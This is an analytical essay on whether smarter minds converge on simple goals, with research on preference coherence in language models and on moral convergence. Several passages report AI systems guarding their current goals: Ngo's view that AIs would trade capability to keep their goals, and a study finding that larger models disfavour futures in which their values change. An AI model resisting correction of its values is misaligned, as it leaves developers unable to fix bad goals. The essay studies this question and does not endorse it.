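An agent might also discard a value because it never affects the agent's choices. One commenter imagines a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. Since he would always lose more money and power by killing than the thrill was worth, he gives up nothing by training himself out of the urge. This makes his goals simpler without changing anything he does. A desire for simplicity would need some strength of its own to override values that did affect his choices. It would also need a limit, or it would remove all his values, since having none is simplest.

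### When the concepts change

A commenter thinks Ngo confuses a shorter description of a goal with a simpler goal. He imagines a limited AI that sees the numbers from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It doesn't know what these numbers have in common, so it stores them as a list. Later it becomes more intelligent, learns the concept of an even number, and restates its goal as "pick an even number".

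If the list uses one bit per number to record whether each of the ten is acceptable, it takes 10 bits. If "even" is one of 16 concepts the improved AI has for classifying numbers, naming it takes 4 bits. The description is shorter, but the AI wants exactly what it wanted before. By this reasoning, a more intelligent system could describe human values in fewer bits and still have human values.

Whether the goal stays the same depends on which cases the AI meets next. Given the numbers from 11 to 20, an AI with the list will pick none of them, while an AI that wants even numbers will accept 12. The two descriptions lead to different choices only in new cases, much as the utilitarian and her younger self agree about most lies.

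Ngo answers with the example of someone who thinks the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. Once he learns that the earth is round, he can keep this goal only by inventing an elaborate fiction in which the photographs from space are fake and the laws of physics are wrong. He will probably change it to one that fits his new picture of the world, such as going into space, reaching one of the poles or exploring unknown places. Ngo thinks that whatever simplifies our concepts also pushes us to adapt our goals in this way.

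Many goals fall between these two extremes. Someone who thought air was a basic substance might have had a goal involving air. Chemists have since found that it is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. He could now define his goal by these proportions, but he would have to decide how far they may vary, and at what pressures and temperatures the mixture still counts. He could instead care about gases in general, which is a simpler idea, but that would be a different goal.

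Both sides seem to be right about some goals. If a concept still makes sense in light of better knowledge, as evenness does, its description can get shorter without its meaning changing, but a concept that no longer makes sense has to change. Human values probably include both kinds. Learning that the brain is made of atoms gives people little reason to redefine friendship, but someone whose main goal was to save souls would have to rethink it if he became convinced that souls don't exist.

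The flat-earth example also doesn't show that new concepts push goals toward squiggles. The three replacements are very different, and the explorer would choose among them partly by asking what he had liked about the edge of the world. Ngo himself had argued in 2023 that even a superintelligent system would have concepts at many scales. He thought "maximize power" might be simple for such a system and much closer to its earlier values than any pattern of molecules, and that "maximize human flourishing" might not be much more complicated.

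### Whether smarter minds have fewer goals

Another commenter noticed that more intelligent animals seem to have more complex goals, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if intelligence simplified goals. A dog appears to want more things than a single-celled paramecium, and a person more than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind may represent any given thing more compactly, but it also represents many things, such as calculus, that a simpler mind like a mouse's can't represent at all.

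A defender of Ngo's argument could reply that most of these extra goals serve a few deeper ones. Tao's many theorems might all be ways of satisfying curiosity. This reply fits the move from compression to systematicity, since a systematic mind can have any number of smaller goals under a simple one. But then we should compare the deepest goals of different organisms, and a person still seems to have more of them than a paramecium. The comparison is also weak evidence about what happens when a single mind becomes more intelligent and thinks about what it wants, because evolution gave these organisms both their goals and their intelligence.

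One of Ngo's critics said that his moral goals were certainly not simpler than they had been in childhood, and that each time he grew wiser, he appreciated more of the detail in what he cared about.

### Protecting the goals one has

An agent also has a reason to stop its goals from changing. In Shulman's example, a mother would refuse any reflection that ended her concern for her children. Ngo finds this objection compelling enough to explore further. He thinks AI systems will give up some intelligence or capability, if necessary, to keep their goals. The objection applies however intelligent an AI becomes, unlike objections based on the limits of present systems.

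He expected early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more. But the objection counts mainly against squiggles, because a system that wants power has just as much reason to protect that goal as one that wants to help people.

It may also fail if the change is gradual. Suppose an agent accepts any simplification that loses no more than 1 per cent of what it currently values. If it loses 1 per cent each time and the losses compound, after 500 steps it has kept less than 1 per cent of what it valued at the start (0.99^500). To prevent this, the agent has to compare each new version of its goals with the original as well as with the previous one.

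To protect its values, an agent also needs control over the process that changes them. A system may be able to stop reflecting on its values, but it may not be able to stop its developers from adjusting its parameters. And an agent that is unsure what its values are has some reason to let them develop, since it can't protect values it hasn't yet worked out.

Theories of ideal agents usually treat simplicity as fundamental. Ngo asked what such theories would look like if they treated preserving existing goals as equally fundamental, and announced a research programme on this called *coalitional agency*. A later essay, *distributed vs centralized agents*, discusses a related question about groups, using the example of a country whose citizens all hate their dictator but can't act together to remove him. They could appoint a leader, or each of them could value honesty, which would make it easier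 for everyone to learn how much the others hate him. Valuing honesty can work even if the citizens ultimately want different things.

If the parts of a single mind can cooperate in a similar way, the mind does not need a simpler goal to govern its conflicting ones. Honesty in this example is a shared rule that lets different goals coexist, whereas the utilitarian used it as a rule of thumb for pursuing a single goal.

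### What people do when they reflect

Humans are the only minds we have watched reflect on their values for long periods, and reflection doesn't affect them all in the same way. Ngo notes that when a thought experiment challenges a moral theory, utilitarians tend to accept the strange conclusion, while people who believe in moral rules tend to add an exception.

The habit of looking for general principles may come from a particular culture. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people stories in which someone broke a taboo without hurting anyone, then asked whether it was wrong and why. Students at the University of Pennsylvania gave reasons easily, while working-class adults outside a McDonald's a few blocks away were often baffled that anyone would need a reason. In one especially disgusting story about a man and a dead chicken, 73 per cent of the students said the man had done nothing wrong.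 They were the only one of Haidt's twelve groups in which most people said so. Many of them set aside their own disgust and applied a single principle, that an act is wrong only if it harms someone.

This suggests that people don't simplify their morals just because they are able to think. Education and the other social and mental pressures that Dai listed probably matter a lot. An AI that learned from the writing of moral philosophers might also pick up the habit of simplifying, but it would be copying a style of reasoning that only some people have.

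Experts in practical skills often become less attached to simple rules. The chess player Josh Waitzkin describes first learning fixed values for the pieces and then general principles for using them. Later, he found that a piece's value depended on everything around it, and much of what he learned was exceptions to the principles. If moral judgement is a skill like chess, reflection could make it more detailed. However, chess has a single simple aim, and players learn the exceptions because they help them win. An outsider who saw only Waitzkin's principles and exceptions might conclude that he had complicated goals. Similarly, a person's growing list of moral exceptions could come from complicated values or from a simple one that is hard to apply.

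People's accounts of their own values are not fully reliable either. One commenter doubts that many self-described utilitarians have really systematized their values. He suspects that the verbal part of them has adopted a theory, while the rest still cares about the same things as before. If so, the theory misdescribes their values, and they will probably feel bad when they follow it against their inclinations.

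### Coherence in language models

Researchers have tested whether more capable language models have more *coherent* preferences, meaning preferences that don't contradict each other, but they have not observed an AI system simplifying its values by reflecting. Ngo's argument gives us reason to expect more coherent preferences in more capable models, since he thinks conflicts between goals are part of what drives a mind to systematize them.

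In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so that a tendency to choose the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all such triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent were cycles. The researchers also fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

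P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ turns a score into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the score is 1 and the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula predicted choices more accurately for larger language models.

Preferences can be coherent without being simple. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so recording an arbitrary choice between each pair takes 124,750 bits. If the choices contain no cycles, they form a ranking, and any ranking of 500 outcomes takes at most about 3,770 bits. Coherence therefore makes preferences much shorter to describe, but it doesn't require the ranking to follow a principle. A ranking based on a goal like "as much pleasure as possible" would take very few bits to describe to a system that knew how much pleasure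 each outcome contained.

The content of the preferences also looks nothing like a single simple goal. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. There was some regularity in how the models valued quantities. The utility of N units of something was often close to

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

which takes only two numbers per good. On this formula, going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from a million to two million. A squiggle-maximizer values the millionth squiggle as much as the first, so these preferences give a model less reason to put all its resources into one thing.

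Most of these results come from what models say about imaginary situations, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose in *AI Revealed Preferences*. When the models picked which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and number of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none.

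Some of this came from weaker models that kept choosing the option in the same position, whatever it was. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened slightly to −0.60, though a second measure, based on rank order, was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues argue that the unfiltered results are more representative, because a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model's choices fit together, but a capable model that has merely stopped favouring option A hasn't necessarily organised its values any better.

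The researchers found varied preferences. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They liked open-ended, reflective questions and disliked real-estate tasks. Few of these preferences look like special cases of one value, though the researchers did not test for that.

Other work separates different kinds of coherence. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, distinguish coherence about economic content from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. A model could trade risk against return in an orderly way and still be swayed by irrelevant features. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test based on the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used. The test arranges outcomes into ladders on which each step should be a clear improvement. This could catch a model that consistently preferred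 smaller benefits to larger ones, which counting cycles would miss because the model's preferences would contain none. Yamin and colleagues (2026) also compared what models say with what they choose and, according to Wang and colleagues, found only moderate coherence.

It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They kept a writing task the same and changed only what would happen if the model succeeded, using outcomes the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake then rated the work. Wang and colleagues report that the experiment found no reliable effect. A model may therefore rank outcomes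 consistently without trying harder to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

Comparisons between small and large models are also weak evidence about reflection. The larger models usually had more training as well as more capacity, and none of them reached its preferences by reflecting on earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

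The same experiment has some bearing on whether systems would protect their goals. The researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and described futures in which its preference between them had reversed. They checked whether the model rated a future lower when the reversed preference had been stronger. Larger models showed this pattern more strongly, which suggests that they were more opposed to large changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes, and the answers were again about imaginary situations. If later systems did act on such a preference, it would slow any drift toward squiggles, but developers would also find it harder to correct a system that already had bad goals.

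## Whether shared simplicity leads minds to good values

Suppose that training or reflection does push different minds toward the same simple goals. This would be good news only if the goals they came to share were also good ones. An optimist needs four premises to reach that conclusion:

1. There is a moral truth, so some goals are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. The moral truth is simple.
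3. Learners with a bias toward simplicity will discover it.
4. Learners that discover it will want to act on it.

If all four premises are true, capable minds will come to share good goals even if nobody designs them to. But the argument depends on every premise. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 13 per cent.

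Some people reach the conclusion more directly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better. Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* for readers who assume that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, and he asks them to argue for this assumption.

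Aaronson's point is weaker than it looks, because most people already care about others to some extent. Learning how much slaves suffered can therefore turn them against slavery. The same facts would only help a mind that cared only about making paperclips to predict what slaves and their owners would do.

Arguments for hedonism, if they work, support the first two premises together. If Ross's pluralism is right, the second premise is probably false. The other two premises could be false even if hedonism is true.

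### Why arithmetic is different

The third premise is easiest to believe if moral truth is like arithmetic, which Minsky expected every capable mind to find. Suppose a warehouse robot has to fill seven crates with eight jars each, but calculates that seven times eight is 54. It fetches 54 jars and ends up two short. A robot that keeps making such mistakes will do almost any job badly, so it has a reason to correct them whatever its goal is.

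A wrong goal doesn't have to cause any failure. A paperclip-maker can run its factory well, make exactly as many paperclips as it expected, and never find a reason to want something else.

Simplicity alone wouldn't lead a learner to arithmetic either. A system in which every sum equals zero is simpler than ordinary addition, but it's useless for counting. Learners settle on ordinary arithmetic because it is the simplest system that works. If nothing tests whether a goal "works" morally, a bias toward simplicity could lead a learner to a goal simpler than the moral truth. Even if the right goal could be described in 12 bits, about 8,000 other descriptions would be at least as short.

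Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky drawing a similar contrast between beliefs and goals. When a belief is wrong, Yudkowsky says, reality "hits back" at the predictions it leads to. Reality does not correct a goal in this way when the goal fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere, and a mind could have any of a great many different goals and still be content with them on reflection. On this view, nothing singles out goals that are friendly to humans from the other possibilities.

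Training can correct goals, but it pushes a system toward whatever its trainers reward. Training leads to the moral truth only if the trainers have found a way to reward it.

### What human agreement shows

People with very different beliefs agree that health and freedom are valuable, and societies around the world have abolished slavery. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, gives several reasons not to rely on such agreement as evidence that minds find moral truth anyway.

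Much of the agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences will both want to cure malaria. But with enough technology, the hedonist might prefer to create minds in unvarying bliss, which have few preferences to satisfy.

People also have reasons to conform. In the nineteenth century, the US government put intense pressure on the Mormon Church to give up polygamy. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

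People have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are still close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Using moral progress as evidence has similar problems. We judge the past by modern values, so we see history as moving toward better ones. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialize first or win wars, or because those values suit industrial economies. Many groups also won rights partly by arguing and protesting for themselves, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

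These alternative explanations could be wrong, and some moral change may well have come from better reasoning. But if the explanations are even partly right, past agreement is weak evidence of what very different minds would conclude after much more thought.

### From knowing to acting

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. According to *internalism*, if you believe stealing is wrong, you will be at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. According to *externalism*, you could sincerely believe it and be no more reluctant.

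If externalism is true, an AI might learn the moral truth and not act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that internalism, which seems to help the optimist, gives people a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would change what they want. This may be why some people dislike hearing about their duty to give to charity. An AI that wanted to protect its present goals would have the same reason, much like the mother in Shulman's example.

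One of their examples is buying a birthday present for your partner. Most people would probably still buy the present even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above a stranger's.

The fourth premise would matter less for a mind that already wanted to do whatever is best. Philosophers call this motive a desire for the good *de dicto*. Someone who helps the poor for this reason would switch if she learned that something else would do more good, whereas someone who helps them because she cares about poor people may carry on.

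"Do what is best" might also be a simple goal for a system that already has the concept, though training would have to favour it over similar goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little sign that this motive is strong in people today, so it might not be strong in a system that learned its motives from them either.

### Pearce and shared feeling

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, gave an account of how knowledge could lead to good action. The website Qualia Computing republished part of it as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019).

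Pearce acknowledges that some sociopaths do well on intelligence tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He argues that their knowledge is incomplete because they don't know what the suffering feels like. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a far more powerful version of this ability. It would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it could not casually hurt anyone.

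In a 2025 interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, Pearce added that the experience of pleasure and pain reveals "the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value". If he is right, feeling pain can correct a mistaken morality much as finding jars missing can correct mistaken arithmetic. This would support both the third and fourth premises, at least for minds that can feel.

Gordon Worley, commenting on the 2019 excerpt, objected that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by using the same machinery that produces its own feelings. A system might predict exactly when someone will scream without feeling anything. The reply was that such a system might take over the world but would not have full-spectrum intelligence. This saves Pearce's claim by limiting it to minds that feel what others feel. The narrower claim gives no reason to expect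 capable minds to be like that.

Shared pain also doesn't guarantee kindness. A nurse who finds her patients' pain unbearable may work harder to relieve it, or she may leave the ward. A mind that could edit itself could also switch off its connection to others' pain.

Pearce does not expect today's kind of AI to become benevolent in this way. He thinks, in what he describes as a minority view, that digital computers can't combine small pieces of experience into a unified mind, so they will never feel pleasure or pain. He told Joy that such a system could fill the world with hedonium, or with its opposite, *dolorium*, without understanding what it was doing. His prediction is about our biological descendants, who he thinks will rewrite their genes and choose ever happier lives. But he fears suffering will last at least several more centuries.

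The values Pearce expects would not be especially friendly to humans either. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want people to remain as they are, and suggests that it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel".

People who think that only pleasure and pain matter also disagree with each other. Pearce is a *negative utilitarian*, who prioritises ending suffering over creating happiness. A classical utilitarian subtracts pain from pleasure, and so values a world with 1,000 units of pleasure and one unit of pain at 999. A negative utilitarian who counts only the pain values the same world at −1, which makes it worse than an empty world.

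In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), a conversation with Ludwig Raal, Pearce says that classical utilitarianism seems to require spreading hedonium at close to the speed of light. He also says he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to treat life as sacred. Maximising pleasure and ending suffering can both be described briefly, and they refer to the same feelings, but the first could favour filling the universe with minds and the second emptying it. Knowing exactly how pleasure and pain feel might therefore not settle how to weigh them.

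### Three meanings of convergence

People use the word *convergence* for at least three different things:

- *The same description.* The minds' goals have the same wording.
- *The same end.* The minds want the same outcomes.
- *A good end.* The minds want the same outcomes, and those outcomes are good.

Suppose that two AI systems each want "as much reward for me as possible". They share 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces one unit of reward for the system that controls it, so each system wants all 100. Their goals have the same description, but "me" refers to a different system in each, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Carlsmith notes that human egoists have the same problem, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

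The two systems would agree if both wanted reward for the first one. But the second would then need a way to specify the first, which may take more bits than "me" does for a system that already has a concept of itself. A bias toward simplicity could therefore give minds goals that match in wording and conflict in practice. (Minds can also share an end without sharing a description, like two drivers who are heading for Paris and for the capital of France.)

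Systems that all want hedonium could work together if they agree on what it is. Their agreement is good only if hedonism is true. If it is false, they might do more harm by agreeing than by disagreeing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people with the right values to bargain with everyone else. If every powerful mind wanted hedonium, nobody with power would bargain for friendship or freedom.

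A strong preference for simplicity might not even lead different minds to the same description. Suppose that every mind takes the shortest goal available, but 1,000 goals tie for shortest, and which one a mind takes depends on accidents of training. Two minds will then take the same goal about once in 1,000 cases, and three will all agree about once in a million. Strengthening the preference for simplicity doesn't make agreement more likely, because the tied goals are equally simple.

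### Whether humans would agree with one another

Carlsmith points out that if human value is fragile, the argument may apply to differences among humans as well as between humans and AI. The best case for fragility he knows of is *extremal Goodhart*, the idea that two standards can agree closely about ordinary options and still disagree completely about the best possible one.

He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Every line follows the same route between two stations, so it doesn't matter which train you take, but the lines later split and end up at opposite sides of the map. Almost every moral system favours giving to charity and opposes stealing from the poor, but they diverge when taken to extremes. A simple utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have people sing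 songs of praise for ever.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept some futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as a life of pleasant illusions. Even two classical utilitarians might differ slightly about which experience is best, with one wanting to fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and the other with "hedonium-2". If any small difference in values destroys nearly all value, each should consider the other as bad as a paperclip-maker. By the same reasoning, someone whose values shift slightly after she reads a novel could become a threat to what she used to care about.

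Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks that many humans would do far better than paperclips. But anyone who wants to avoid it must either weaken the claim that value is fragile or show that people's values would become similar enough after reflection. Carlsmith calls this second option a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If people's shared bodies, upbringing and ways of thinking do make their values similar enough, that might help show how much similarity an AI would need.

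MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why, if there is no moral truth, people who start from different intuitions would settle on exactly the same theory. Even a shared commitment to classical utilitarianism would leave open questions like Shulman's about what counts as pleasure.

For this reason, they doubt the popular view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or AIs. They think it more likely either that something about the world draws very different minds to the same values, or that even humans will mostly disagree. They recommend acting as if broad agreement is possible, mainly because people can do more good if it is, though this isn't evidence that it will happen.

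Simplicity could in principle lead different minds to the same goal. If hedonium-1 were simpler than hedonium-2, a strong bias toward simplicity would favour hedonium-1. But the bias would favour whichever experience was shorter to describe, even if the other felt better.

### How much value a simple goal would keep

Whether a simple goal would be good enough depends partly on how much can go wrong before most of the value is lost. In *No easy eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. They call a moral view *easygoing* if many futures would count as mostly great under it, and *fussy* if very few would.

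On a *linear* view, twice as many resources can produce twice as much value, without limit, so a future must use most of the available resources to achieve most of the possible value. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

On linear views, the value of the future also depends heavily on how civilizations use those resources. If value adds up over separate regions, the best future consists of as many copies as possible of whichever arrangement of matter produces the most value for the resources it uses. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history or a tiny computer running a simple experience of bliss.

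A future like that has the same form as a squiggle-maximizer's. If a linear view is correct, pressure toward additive goals with broad scope would give minds a goal of the right form but not the right pattern to copy, and nearly all the value depends on the pattern.

On a *bounded* view, value has an upper limit, and a much smaller civilization might get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like. In one illustration, this utopia has 80 per cent of the best possible value on a bounded view and 0.01 per cent on an unbounded one. So an AI that gave people good lives in our solar system and left the other stars alone would be a great success on the bounded view, but a great waste on the unbounded one.

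Some bounded views remain fussy because they count good and bad things separately. Suppose one star system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit on value, and suffering counts in the same way. One star system of suffering then cancels at least half of the best possible total, even if happy people live around all the other stars. A shared goal that caused a little suffering as a side effect could then do enormous damage.

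Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only:

0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

If every powerful mind agrees to perfect one factor and leaves the other four to chance, the average rises to 0.5^4, or about 0.06. Even a good shared goal, if it covers only one factor, therefore leaves about 94 per cent of the possible value unachieved on average.

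*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. A mind that pursued a simple goal and ignored suffering could produce a great deal of it. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, however, warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value would be bleak. Our own world with all the harm removed might have only that much value, and most people would be very glad to live there.

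MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average have less than 1 per cent of the value it could have. He now says 5 to 10 per cent, partly because groups that never agree could still trade. For example, people who wanted a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

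This kind of trade works best when the groups want different things or when one of them is easy to satisfy. It works badly between two minds that each want to turn all available matter into their own favourite pattern, which is the kind of goal simplicity supposedly favours. If the pressure led minds to different simple goals, they would disagree and find it hard to compromise. They might also use threats. For instance, a mind that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a mind that did care gave up its resources.

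### Counting goals and aiming at one

Arguments for pessimism often start from the claim that most possible goals are bad. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, MacAskill objects that this is little evidence of which goals are likely. Most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but we can't infer from this how often they will hit it when they aim. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them.

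A published reply accepts that the length of a goal's description doesn't show which goals an AI will get, but argues that it does show how much skill developers would need to produce a good goal on purpose. If the task requires far more skill than they have, we can confidently predict that they will fail. Developers would have to write human values out in full, which seems extremely hard, or make an AI want to work them out for itself. The reply claims that no AI company has a training method that would reliably make an AI want this.

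MacAskill is right that we learn little from counting possible goals, since developers don't choose among them at random. The reply makes a better case for pessimism because it is about how well developers can give a system the goals they intend. But this is easier if the system already has a good concept of what people value, since developers may then need only a simple pointer to it.

A bias toward simplicity consistently pushes minds toward the same goals. A weak bias matters little if developers train each mind carefully and can correct their mistakes in the next one. A strong bias could give every mind the same goal despite their efforts, which is good only if that goal happens to be the one they intended.

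### Four combinations

The likely outcome therefore depends on whether the moral truth is simple and on how strong the pressure toward simple goals is. In the table, *weak* pressure means that training and existing concepts can easily outweigh it, and *strong* pressure means that minds end up with some of the shortest goals they can represent. Readers who don't believe in moral truth can substitute whatever they would value after full reflection.

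| | Weak pressure toward simple goals | Strong pressure toward simple goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The moral truth is simple** | Goals depend mostly on training. The right goal is cheap, but so are many others, and minds agree mainly when their training is similar. The result could be good if developers aim well. If they aim at ordinary human values instead, people may be happy with a future that falls far short of the best. | Minds adopt very short goals. If the truth is the shortest goal they can represent and has no ties, they may agree on it and produce a nearly ideal future, perhaps without humans. If another goal is shorter, the future could be worthless. |
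| **The moral truth is complex** | Minds can keep complicated goals if training provides them. They will probably disagree about details, but careful training and trade could still make the future very good. Careless training could make it very bad. | Minds drop much of what matters. If the missing parts multiply the value of the rest, almost nothing of value survives. If the parts add, a goal that keeps the right few could still do well. Agreement on a bad goal would leave nobody to bargain for a better one. |
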